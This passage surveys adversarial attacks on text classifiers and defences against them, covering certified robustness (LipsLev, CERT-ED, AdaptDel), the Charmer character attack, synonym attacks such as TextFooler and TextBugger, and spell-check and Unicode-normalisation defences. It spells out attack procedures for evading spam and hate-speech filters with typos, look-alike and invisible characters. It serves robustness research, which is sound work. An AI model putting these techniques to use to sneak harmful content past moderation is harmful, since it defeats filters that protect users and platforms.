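where G is the most that one edit can change the lead, and the brackets mean rounding down. LipsLev calculates an upper limit for G by multiplying together a limit for each layer of the network. In an ordinarily trained network this product is far too large to be useful. On film reviews it ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how the calculation measured distance, and not one review could be certified. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

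An edit can fall anywhere in the text, even on a first letter or a space. The table gives the percentage of texts that were labelled correctly. The last three columns include only those that were also safe from the stated number of edits.

| Texts | No attack | One edit, trying them all | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
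| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

LipsLev's certificates are guaranteed to be correct, but they miss many safe texts. On AG's News, 62.1% of the texts were safe from any single edit, and LipsLev could certify only 38.8%. It is much faster than trying every edit, taking about a hundredth of a second per news item instead of 29 seconds.

The method works only for convolutional networks, an older design that is less accurate than BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers such as BERT have no fixed limit on how much a small change can move their scores. Word pieces are another obstacle, because one edit can change how a whole word is split.

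Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, can certify any classifier, including transformers, by holding a vote. Their program makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes a random 90% or so of the words from each, and classifies what is left. The label with the most votes wins. If an attacker has replaced two words, both are missing from 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the copies on average, and those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most 19% of the votes. At worst the winner loses all of these and the runner-up gains them, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 38 points. With a deletion rate p, the number of edits certified is

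r = ⌊logₚ(1 − lead ÷ 2)⌋

If one label gets 95% of the votes and the other 5%, the lead is 0.9 and r is 5. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most six edits when p is 0.9.

These edits add, remove or replace whole words, so a misspelled word counts as one edit no matter how badly it is misspelled, and so does a word swapped for a synonym. The guarantee is statistical because the program estimates the votes from a sample. Each certificate in the tests holds with 95% confidence.

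On spam, CERT-ED barely reduced accuracy, from 98.0% to 97.8%, and the median certificate covered six words. On long film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median certificate covered only two words. The opinion in a review can depend on a single adjective, as Huang and colleagues point out, and most of the copies will be missing that adjective. DeepWordBug still reduced accuracy on these reviews to 49.9%, compared with 30.0% without a defence.

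A fixed deletion rate keeps more of a long text than a classifier usually needs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length, so it keeps about 13 words of any longer-than-average Yelp review. Across four datasets, its methods increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%. The paper also reports that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to only four or five more word edits, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by several million. On Yelp reviews with five labels, the average certificate still covered slightly less than one word edit, counting mislabelled reviews as zero. Clean accuracy on these reviews was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% for the undefended model.

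Voting also takes a lot of computation, since CERT-ED and AdaptDel run the classifier 5,000 times for each text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this computation with a quick check, such as whether the classifier's top score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unattacked inputs, so that on average no more than a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%, pass the check with a label changed by an attack. In a test on images, the full method certified 70% of images using 1,950 runs per image for the certificate, while the quick check certified 56% using one run. Because the limit is an average over all inputs, the failures could be concentrated in one kind of text, such as short reviews.

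## Character changes that spell checkers miss or miscorrect

The published results for word recognisers and for RobEn come from tests in which the attacker had to follow strict rules. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, list five. The attacker

- keeps the first letter of every word,
- keeps the last letter of every word,
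- leaves words of fewer than four letters alone,
- edits each word at most once, and
- uses only lowercase English letters.

A word here means anything between two spaces, and the rules also forbid adding or removing a space.

### Where the rules come from

The rules about first and last letters come from research on reading. Davis and Norris trace the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis at Nottingham University, which found that jumbling the middle letters of words had little effect on readers. A popular internet message later exaggerated this into a claim that letter order hardly matters. Rayner, White and Liversedge (2006) tested the claim and found that some jumbled sentences are fairly easy to read and others are not. They also found that jumbling nearly always slows reading. Davis puts the slowdown at 11%, and adds that replacing letters or moving the outer ones slows readers more.

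This supports keeping the first and last letters in place, at least when the attacker jumbles the letters within a word. It supports the rules as a whole less strongly, because three of the four usual edits add, drop or replace letters instead of jumbling them.

A real attacker has little reason to follow the rules. A spammer doesn't mind if people read the message a little more slowly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a label depends on the whole text, so an attacker can make one word unreadable as long as the text keeps its overall meaning. Some forbidden edits barely slow the reader, such as Sperduti and Moreo's example of "cl0sed" for "closed", which breaks only the rule about lowercase letters.

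### Charmer

To see how much the defences depended on the rules, Abad Rocamora and colleagues built Charmer, an attack that can change any character in a text. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 positions to consider, which are the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends. The review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" has 60 characters, so it has 121 positions. Charmer works as follows:

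1. Put a space at each position in turn, or delete the space if there is one already, and see how much closer the classifier comes to a wrong label.
2. Keep the 20 positions where this does the most damage.
3. At each of them, try every character in the alphabet, and also try a deletion.
4. Make the most damaging change. If the label is still right, start again, up to a limit of ten changes for short reviews.

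Charmer measures the damage by subtracting the right label's score from the highest score of any wrong label. The attack succeeds when the result reaches zero. Its alphabet contains every character in the dataset, so it can include digits, capitals and punctuation.

Charmer changed every correct prediction of an undefended BERT sentiment model, with an average of 1.5 edits. The table gives its success rate in percent against the same kind of model protected by each defence. Each middle row shows the result of lifting one rule and keeping the other four.

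| What the attacker may do | Word recogniser | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all five rules | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Also edit short words | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Also edit a word more than once | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Also change last letters | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| Also change first letters | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Also use other characters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| Ignore all five rules | 100 | 100 |

RobEn's guarantee held when the attacker made only permitted typos. The exact figures from Jones and colleagues imply that these typos could change at most about 3% of RobEn's correct labels on film reviews, and the Charmer attack changed 0.96%. But the protection almost disappears once the attacker can use a digit or a punctuation mark. RobEn gives the same code to all strings that it can't match to a word, so one odd character in "beautiful" is probably enough to hide the word from the classifier.

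The word recogniser did badly even under the rules, because Charmer could edit up to ten words and the original test allowed only two edits. Without the rules, the recogniser seems to have made the attack slightly easier. Charmer needed 1.3 edits on average to fool the defended model and 1.5 to fool BERT alone.

These rates describe a worst case. Like DeepWordBug, Charmer needs the classifier's scores, and getting them takes many queries. The reviews in this test average about 214 positions, so with a 60-character alphabet the first edit alone would take about 1,400 queries. Limiting the number of queries would make a service much harder to attack this way.

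Some successful attacks may also have changed the review's meaning. One edit turns "not" into "now", and Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked similarity with a language model instead of asking readers. Changes in meaning are unlikely to explain most of the results, because allowing edits to short words made little difference on its own.

### Training on character attacks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues think training the classifier itself on attacked texts is more promising. They generated new attacks throughout training and used TRADES, a method that penalises the model when its answer differs between the original and attacked texts. They trained one group of models against Charmer, limited to one edit, and another against TextGrad, which replaces words. The success rates are for Charmer with one edit and for the synonym attack TextFooler.

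| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Character attack success (%) | Word attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| On character attacks | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| On word attacks | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

By these figures, training on character attacks raised accuracy after one edit from about 33% to about 69%, but lowered clean accuracy by five points. The gain is much larger than the roughly one point that Pruthi and colleagues got from adversarial training with BERT, also after one edit. However, when training on character attacks was tested, the attacker could make only one edit, the same number as in training, so the protection may not extend to an attacker who makes two or three.

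The training gave no protection against synonyms. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also conclude that training on word attacks makes a model more vulnerable to character attacks, but the evidence is weak because the difference is 3.3 points and the standard deviation across the five training runs was 4.9.

Sperduti and Moreo see a general limit to this approach, because training examples can't cover every possible misspelling and people keep inventing new ones. They cite 2018 experiments on translation and grammatical labelling in which models trained on one kind of misspelling still did noticeably worse on others.

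### What lookup and correction miss

Most spell checkers are designed to correct a few wrong keystrokes. Other character changes can pass the dictionary lookup or cause the corrector to choose the wrong word.

| Change | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another real word | "bat" for "bad" | The word passes the lookup. |
| An added space | "relent less" | Both parts pass the lookup. |
| A missing space | "nofun" | The closest single word is "noun". |
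| A look-alike character | "cl0sed" | A filter that skips strings with digits misses it. |
| An invisible character | A word that looks normal on screen | The lookup fails, but a reviewer sees no mistake. |
| Spelling by sound | "dreyvinn" for "driving" | The right word is three edits away. |

A spell checker can use context to detect real-word errors, but Wilcox-O'Hearn found that this produces many false alarms. The same applies to added spaces, though the checker must also consider joining neighbouring words. To handle missing spaces, it needs a step that splits joined words, like the one Kulal and colleagues added to their phishing detector. Without this step, a corrector may change "nofun" to "noun", which removes the negative opinion.

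Look-alike characters can come from anywhere in Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a number. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different number, so a computer treats "bаd" with the Cyrillic letter as a different string from "bad". A filter that treats any word with foreign letters as belonging to another language will let the string through.

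One solution is to use a model that works from the appearance of the text. Sperduti and Moreo describe PIXEL, a 2023 language model that processes text as an image and handles look-alike characters well. This approach would not help with "dreyvinn", which sounds similar to "driving" but looks quite different.

### BERT-Defense

In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tried to repair all these kinds of change without training on any of them. Their program uses both the spelling of each string and the context around it. In the attacked sentence "A mwn is dricing a caf", for example, "caf" could be "car", "cab" or "cat" from its spelling alone.

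The program first compares each string with every entry in BERT's vocabulary and gives closer entries a higher probability. It also compares entries with parts of a string, so it can consider splitting "isdriving" into "is" and "driving". It then hides one word at a time, has BERT predict the word from the rest of the sentence, and multiplies the two probabilities:

P(word | string, context) ∝ P(word | string) × P(word | context)

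At first the context contains misspellings too, such as "mwn" and "dricing", so the program makes about two passes through the sentence, using its latest predictions as context for the next one. If the text can be split into words in several ways, the program uses GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to help choose the most fluent result.

Keller and colleagues altered 400 sentences in various ways and compared the program with Pyspellchecker and the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives a score for similarity of meaning (higher is better), followed by the average number of character edits still needed to turn the output into the original sentence.

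| Attack | BERT-Defense | Pyspellchecker | Word recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 0.83 / 2.0 | 0.60 / 2.8 | 0.42 / 5.9 |
| Moved word boundaries | 0.82 / 2.0 | 0.46 / 4.5 | 0.40 / 6.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.70 / 5.0 | 0.39 / 8.5 | 0.26 / 12.5 |
| Spelling by sound | 0.57 / 8.8 | 0.40 / 8.3 | 0.30 / 11.3 |
| Jumbled inner letters | 0.54 / 9.9 | 0.44 / 9.3 | 0.52 / 7.0 |
| Two random attacks | 0.50 / 11.5 | 0.27 / 12.0 | 0.23 / 13.9 |

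BERT-Defense kept more of the meaning in every row, but in two rows its output was further from the original spelling than Pyspellchecker's. This is because it looks for a sensible sentence. When it fails, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, while the other two tools leave nonsense words. It turned one badly damaged news headline, which originally began "china gives us regulators access", into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". A fluent mistake could be worse for a classifier than an obvious one because nothing marks it as unreliable.

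The comparison may be unfair to the word recogniser, which did poorly even on the keyboard typos it was trained on. It changed "A man ix riding" to "a man imax riding", which suggests that its vocabulary came from film reviews. The test sentences covered other subjects.

A second version of BERT-Defense uses knowledge of the attacks. For instance, it assigns a low penalty to inserting vowels into a string that has none, and it recognises anagrams. This version reduced the remaining edits from 9.9 to 2.8 for jumbled inner letters and from 5.0 to 2.3 for look-alike characters, but only from 8.8 to 7.6 for spelling by sound.

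Keller and colleagues also paid 27 people to restore some of the sentences, after showing them three examples. The version of BERT-Defense given information about the attacks did about as well as the people overall, and the general version did slightly worse. People were better at restoring spellings based on sound and worse at restoring words with all their letters shuffled. They also made slightly more mistakes than BERT-Defense when copying unaltered sentences, so they were not a demanding standard. Their results also show that some of these attacks were too strong to be useful, because people must still be able to understand the altered text.

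BERT-Defense took 8 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer, compared with 1.3 seconds for Pyspellchecker and 0.1 seconds for the word recogniser. Keller and colleagues scored only the restored text, so it is unclear how much the program would help a classifier. They also used random attacks and did not search for changes that BERT-Defense would repair wrongly.

### Normalising characters

Software can use fixed rules, without a language model, to replace look-alike characters and remove invisible ones before the text reaches the spell checker or classifier. NFKC, one of Unicode's standard normalisation forms, converts decorative and full-width letters to ordinary ones. It doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because these are separate letters, and it leaves zero-width spaces in place, so a defence needs extra rules for both.

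*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a fuller set of rules developed at Meta. The Adversarial Text Normalizer uses tables to replace look-alike Unicode characters with the keyboard characters they imitate. If a word has too many punctuation marks inside it, the normalizer removes them, unless the word resembles a web address. It also uses a list of commonly censored abusive words to restore them when punctuation replaces their middle letters.

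They tested it on five hate-speech classifiers already trained on difficult examples written by people. The table shows the classifiers' average score.

| Change to the text | Without normalizer (%) | With normalizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
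| Spaces inside words | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Look-alike keyboard characters, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The normalizer reversed nearly all the damage from unusual Unicode characters and didn't lower the score on unaltered text. On a second dataset, HateCheck, invisible characters reduced one classifier's score from 49.5% to 0.6%, and the normalizer restored it to 49.5%. The normalizer did little about spaces and nothing about typos, so it complements a spell corrector and should run first.

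Some models come with software that already handles some of these character changes. BERT's standard software removes invisible characters before splitting the text into word pieces. When Bitton and colleagues tested models that judge whether one statement follows from another, BERT scored 53.8% with or without invisible characters, while RoBERTa fell from 62.1% to 35.5%. ALBERT lost less than a point to decorative fonts, probably because its software normalises them.

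The normalizer processed about 77 texts a second on a server without a graphics card. Developers can add a rule for a new trick without retraining the classifier. But Bitton and colleagues designed and tested it for English, and rules that replace accented letters with plain ones would damage text in other languages. In Spanish, for example, they would change "papá" (dad) to "papa" (potato).

Unusual characters can also be evidence of an attack. People rarely type a Cyrillic letter inside an English word by accident, so flagging such words should cause fewer false alarms than flagging misspellings. Invisible characters need more care because Persian spelling and some emoji use them legitimately.

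### Why a defence needs adaptive tests

Many tests of a defence use a fixed sample of texts that an attack has altered to fool an undefended classifier. Gao and colleagues tested autocorrect this way. Such a test makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker can't adapt to the defence.

Suppose 20 different edits to a review would each change its label, and a corrector repairs 90% of such edits. If a fixed test sample contains one of these edits per review, the corrector will restore about 90% of the labels. An adaptive attacker can try all 20 edits and needs only one to get through. If the corrector's mistakes are independent, it will repair all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In practice, some edits will fail for the same reason, so the drop from 90% may be smaller.

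A fixed sample of altered texts can even make a change that offers no protection look like a defence. Charmer stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts may only just fool the model it attacked. Abad Rocamora and colleagues gave texts altered by Charmer and TextFooler to other models, where they succeeded considerably less often. Replacing one undefended model with another would therefore appear to block many attacks, although an attacker could run the search again on the new model.

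The search also has to include the edits a real attacker could make. Pruthi and colleagues attacked their recogniser and classifier together, but only under the rules about letters and short words. Charmer later searched more widely without those rules, and the protection disappeared.

Bitton and colleagues asked security specialists at Meta to disguise hateful messages, first from their own knowledge and then with access to the normalizer's code. On the 98 resulting messages, the normalizer raised the average score from 39.5% to 41.3%, compared with a gain of almost 28 points on automatically inserted invisible characters. The specialists often used typos and keyboard look-alikes, which the normalizer doesn't repair, and also repeated letters or replaced words with emoji. The sample is small, but it is a better guide to how the normalizer would perform once attackers knew about it.

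The same problem affects tests of large language models. Sperduti and Moreo review four benchmarks whose misspellings were all produced with TextBugger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did noticeably worse on misspelled texts, though they were more robust than smaller models. When the misspellings were in the instructions instead, GPT-4 did much better than the other models. But every model in a benchmark is tested on the same altered texts, so these results don't show how well GPT-4 would handle misspellings chosen to fool it.

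Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on Llama 2-Chat 7B, which they used as a sentiment classifier. They used a faster version of Charmer that considers only one position for each edit. It changed 95.5% of the model's correct predictions, while DeepWordBug changed 50.8%. It needed 2.6 edits on average, compared with 1.7 against BERT, so the larger model was somewhat harder to fool. Llama 2 and GPT-4 both date from 2023, and newer models may be more robust. The 2026 tests on ModernBERT showed that smaller classifiers are still vulnerable.

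## Why synonym substitution passes a spell checker

Synonym substitution leaves no misspelling for a spell checker to find. A filter based on dictionary lookup passes the substitute because it checks only whether each word is in its dictionary, but a checker that also uses context may flag it, depending on which words the attacker chooses.

### The dictionary argument

Suppose a detector's only information about a text is whether each word is in its dictionary. Let d(w) be 1 if the word w is in the dictionary and 0 if it is not. For a text with words w₁ to wₙ, the detector computes

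output = h(d(w₁), d(w₂), …, d(wₙ))

where h can be any rule, such as flagging the text if more than 5% of the values are 0. If an attacker replaces one dictionary word with another, its value stays at 1 and the other values don't change. The rule h receives the same list as before, so it gives the same output. This is true for every threshold and for any number of replacements.

"A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" produces a list of nine 1s. Changing "beautiful" to "lovely" produces the same list. The replacement doesn't have to be a synonym, since "hideous" also produces the same list. A corrector that changes only words missing from its dictionary will pass all three versions to the classifier unchanged.

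The filter therefore flags attacked texts as often as it would have flagged the originals. If attackers choose texts with a typical number of misspellings, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the filter does no better than flagging texts at random. If 1% of texts were attacked, only 1% of the flags would be correct.

The argument fails if the substitute isn't in the filter's dictionary, or if the detector uses more than the dictionary lookup. If the dictionary contains the substitute but not the original word, the filter flags fewer words after the attack than before.

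RobEn has a similar weakness because it groups words by spelling, so "beautiful" and "lovely" are unlikely to share a code. Wang and colleagues describe a defence, the Synonyms Encoding Method, that instead gives synonyms the same code.

### How a synonym attack chooses its words

A synonym attack lists possible substitutes for each word, then searches for a combination that changes the label. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, use the example "I love this movie". If "love" can become "like" or "favor", and "movie" can become "film" or "picture", the sentence has nine versions, including the original. A twenty-word text with eight substitutes for each word would have about 10¹⁹ versions, far too many to try.

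Most attacks find substitutes by looking for words with similar vectors. These vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, so opposites can have similar vectors because they often appear in the same kinds of sentence. Li and colleagues point out that in word2vec, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbour of "worst" can be "better". A method called counter-fitting moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of opposites further apart.

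Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used counter-fitted vectors to attack an LSTM trained on long film reviews. Their attack alters a review as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours, leaving out any beyond a set distance.
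3. Use a language model to keep the four that fit the surrounding words best.
4. Insert the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

The attack makes 60 altered copies of the review in this way. If none gets the wrong label, it chooses pairs of copies, favouring those with the highest scores for the wrong label. It combines each pair into a new copy by taking every word at random from one or the other, then alters one more word. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds. This kind of search is called a genetic algorithm because it imitates breeding and mutation.

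The attack changed 97% of the model's correct labels, replacing an average of 14.7% of the words under a limit of 20%. Applying the four steps repeatedly to a single copy changed only 52% of the labels. One review, which the model had rated negative with 78% confidence, complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", and the model then rated the review positive with 60% confidence.

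TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), uses a simpler search. It ranks the words by importance and works down the list, skipping function words. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors and removes those with a different part of speech. It then uses a separate model to compare the sentence's meaning before and after each substitution, and removes candidates that change it too much. If any remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler uses the one of these that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise it uses the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct label, and moves on to the next word.

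The table shows the results against BERT.

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy with no attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words replaced (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
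| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

TextFooler did even better against an LSTM on the long film reviews, changing 99.7% of the LSTM's correct labels by replacing 5.1% of the words. Most of TextFooler's effect comes from choosing the right words to replace. When it replaced the same share of words at random in the short reviews, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5%.

As with Charmer, a limit on queries would make the attack harder to carry out. Denying attackers access to the model also helps more than it did against DeepWordBug. When Jin and colleagues gave two other models long reviews altered to fool BERT, those models still labelled about 85% correctly. One likely reason is that TextFooler, unlike DeepWordBug, stops as soon as the label changes.

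Researchers have continued to refine these attacks. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports a success rate above 90% with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, although some of the attack's substitutes are not synonyms. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) returns to genetic algorithms and claims to reduce accuracy more than other leading attacks.

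### Why a model treats near-synonyms differently

A classifier doesn't learn what words mean from a dictionary. It learns how they relate to the labels in its training data. Consider a very simple sentiment model that gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose it has learned these weights for the running example:

| Word | Weight |
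|---|---|
| triumph | +1.5 |
| beautiful | +2.0 |
| relentless | −0.5 |
| downbeat | −1.2 |
| darkness | −1.0 |

The total is +0.8, so the model labels the review positive. "Lovely" might have a weight of only +1.0, perhaps because reviewers often called dull films lovely to look at. Replacing "beautiful" with "lovely" lowers the total to −0.2, and the label becomes negative. A reader may also find "lovely" slightly weaker praise, but would still consider the review positive.

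Weights for less common words are also unreliable. TextFooler attacked models trained on short film reviews that total only about 180,000 words, so many synonyms will have appeared just a few times. BERT was pretrained on far more text and doesn't simply add up weights, but it still learns what counts as praise in a film review from the same small set of labels. The attacker can search the substitutes for the one the model has learned least well.

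Several small shifts can add up to a wrong label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* shows ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on BERT. Nine succeeded, and in seven of those the model's confidence in the wrong label was below 66%. The attack had pushed these reviews only slightly past the point where the label changes.

### Why context-aware checkers miss the change

A context-aware checker can catch a real-word error such as "bat" for "bad", but the one built by Wilcox-O'Hearn considers only corrections that are one edit away from the word in the text. For "lovely" it might consider "lively" or "lonely", but never "beautiful". It therefore can't restore the original word after a synonym substitution, even when the substitute is obviously out of place.

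It could still notice that "lovely" fits badly and change it to something else, but that is unlikely if "lovely" already suits the sentence.

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a language model to remove the candidate replacements that fit the context worst, which are the ones a context-aware checker would be most likely to flag. An attacker could go further and run the checker itself, discarding every candidate it flags.

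The language-model step doesn't guarantee fluency, because it keeps the best four of eight candidates even if all eight fit badly. TextFooler has no such step and relies on part of speech and sentence similarity, so it introduces more grammatical errors.

### TextBugger and Microsoft's spell checker

Li and colleagues tested a context-aware checker against an attack that mixes misspellings with word substitutions. For each word it attacks, TextBugger tries five changes and keeps the one that most lowers the score of the right label. Their examples for "foolish" are:

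| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two letters | fooilsh |
| Replace a letter with a look-alike or a nearby key | fo0lish |
| Replace the word | silly |

They used TextBugger and DeepWordBug to alter film reviews and online comments until commercial services and other classifiers mislabelled them. They then ran the altered texts through Microsoft Azure's context-aware spell-check service. The table shows the attack success rates in percent, without and then with the checker.

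| Texts | Classifier | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Google Cloud | 70.1 / 22.2 | 43.6 / 15.9 |
| | IBM Watson | 97.1 / 27.1 | 34.5 / 12.2 |
| | Microsoft Azure | 100.0 / 32.2 | 56.3 / 15.9 |
| | Amazon AWS | 100.0 / 20.8 | 68.1 / 9.8 |
| | Facebook fastText | 85.4 / 21.1 | 67.0 / 13.6 |
| Short film reviews | Google Cloud | 86.9 / 38.2 | 67.3 / 26.9 |
| | IBM Watson | 98.8 / 36.3 | 70.8 / 17.7 |
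| | Microsoft Azure | 96.8 / 30.8 | 71.3 / 13.8 |
| | Amazon AWS | 95.7 / 31.1 | 69.1 / 22.1 |
| | Facebook fastText | 65.5 / 28.6 | 37.0 / 10.2 |
| Toxic comments | Google Perspective | 60.1 / 35.6 | 33.5 / 16.5 |
| | IBM | 61.8 / 14.8 | 9.1 / 4.3 |
| | Facebook fastText | 58.2 / 29.0 | 31.8 / 13.9 |
| | ParallelDots | 82.1 / 40.3 | 79.3 / 35.1 |
| | Aylien | 68.4 / 42.7 | 53.1 / 30.4 |

The checker reduced the success rate in every row, but many attacks still worked. Against Perspective, TextBugger's success rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6%, so about three in five of its successful attacks still succeeded.

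The checker corrected fewer than 10% of word substitutions, which were the hardest change for it to undo. Added spaces were the easiest to correct in the film reviews, and missing letters were the easiest in the comments. People also had more trouble spotting word substitutions than any of the misspellings.

TextBugger remained stronger than DeepWordBug after spell checking mainly because it had been stronger to begin with. Li and colleagues suggest that these substitutions partly explain the difference, but their table gives little support for that. If the rates before and after checking refer to the same texts, the checker stopped about 73% of TextBugger's successful attacks on long film reviews and 75% of DeepWordBug's, and about half of each on toxic comments. The gap was clear only on short reviews, where the checker stopped 63% of TextBugger's and 71% of DeepWordBug's. TextBugger also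 used word substitution less than most of its other changes, so substitutions could contribute only a little to its overall results.

The test also favours the defence because Li and colleagues finalised the altered texts before adding the checker, so the attack could not adapt to it. They point out that attackers could respond with more word substitutions, which the checker almost never corrects.

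An attack can give up misspellings without becoming weaker. On long film reviews, Jin and colleagues list a success rate of 86.7% for TextBugger against an LSTM, with 6.9% of the words changed, compared with 99.7% and 5.1% for their own attack, TextFooler. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models separately, and TextFooler considers up to 50 substitutes for each word while TextBugger considers five.

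### Substitutions that leave odd forms

Wang and colleagues call spell checking "partly useful" against word-level attacks in their survey, which seems to contradict the argument that synonyms pass because they are dictionary words. They cite tests of autocorrect and of Microsoft's checker. The autocorrect test used only misspellings, so their only evidence about substitutions is the small share that Microsoft's checker corrected.

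One explanation for those corrections is that TextBugger takes its substitutes from GloVe, a set of vectors learned from web pages, which includes many strings that a dictionary would not. In one comment it replaced "hell" with "helled", which a spell checker could flag as a non-word. The table compares this with other published substitutions.

| Original | Substitute | Would it pass a dictionary lookup? | What looks wrong |
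|---|---|---|---|
| hell | helled | No | It isn't a standard word. |
| no | No | Yes, if the lookup ignores capitals | There is a capital in mid-sentence. |
| a grating, emaciated flick | a grates, lanky flick | Yes | The grammar is wrong. |
| a surprisingly romantic ride | a surprisingly sappy motorbike | Yes | "Motorbike" has the wrong sense. |
| runner | racer | Yes | Nothing |

Replacing "no" with "No" changes only the capitalisation, but it helped to fool a classifier that had separate vectors for the two forms. Converting text to lower case before classifying it would remove the difference. The substitution of "racer" for "runner" comes from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues use it as an example of a change that a word recogniser would struggle to detect. Elsewhere in their survey, they say that spell checking does not perform well against word-level attacks,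 which is a better summary. An attacker can avoid non-words like "helled" by checking each substitute against a dictionary.

A grammar checker could catch errors like "a grates", but not reliably. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that LanguageTool, an open-source grammar and spelling checker, missed most of the wrong verb forms they tested.

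They also examined how often the substitutes were really synonyms. One attack, PWWS, takes them from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", "commend" matches the intended sense but "urge" does not. In news items, only 20.2% of 26,600 PWWS substitutes matched the sense of the original word. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in some other sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word.

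The counter-fitted vectors used by TextFooler also produced few synonyms. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and 1.55 were different forms of the word. WordNet did not list the other 27 or so as synonyms.

These figures probably make the substitutes look worse than they are. WordNet may not list every acceptable replacement, and the software that identified the intended sense can make mistakes. The 30 neighbours are also only candidates, which TextFooler would filter before using one. Still, the words these attacks substitute often aren't true synonyms. A spell checker misses them anyway because they are spelled correctly.

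### How many attacks preserve the meaning

Some substitutions damage a review's meaning or grammar, and an attack that changes what the review says hasn't necessarily fooled the classifier. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues for such damage.

Ten people saw each original text side by side with its altered version and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An attack needed an average of at least 4 to pass. TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack scored 2.70.

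LanguageTool found more grammatical errors after the attack than before it in 50% of the texts attacked by TextFooler and 32% of those attacked by the genetic attack, or 38% overall. Many of these were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294.

People could also often tell which texts had been altered. When shown short reviews of films, some original and some altered by TextFooler, they classified 69.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered reviews, but also mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

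Earlier studies had been more favourable. In Jin and colleagues' study, people's ratings gave TextFooler's short film reviews a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues attribute such results to asking about similarity, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning is different. Asking directly whether the meaning is the same is a better test.

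However, an attacker may not need to preserve the exact meaning. Someone trying to get a hostile review past a sentiment model only needs readers to see that it is hostile. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 92.3% of people's answers gave the altered reviews their original sentiment label. Jin and colleagues report 92% agreement for TextFooler. By this standard, most of the attacks are valid, even if many of the substitutes are poor synonyms.

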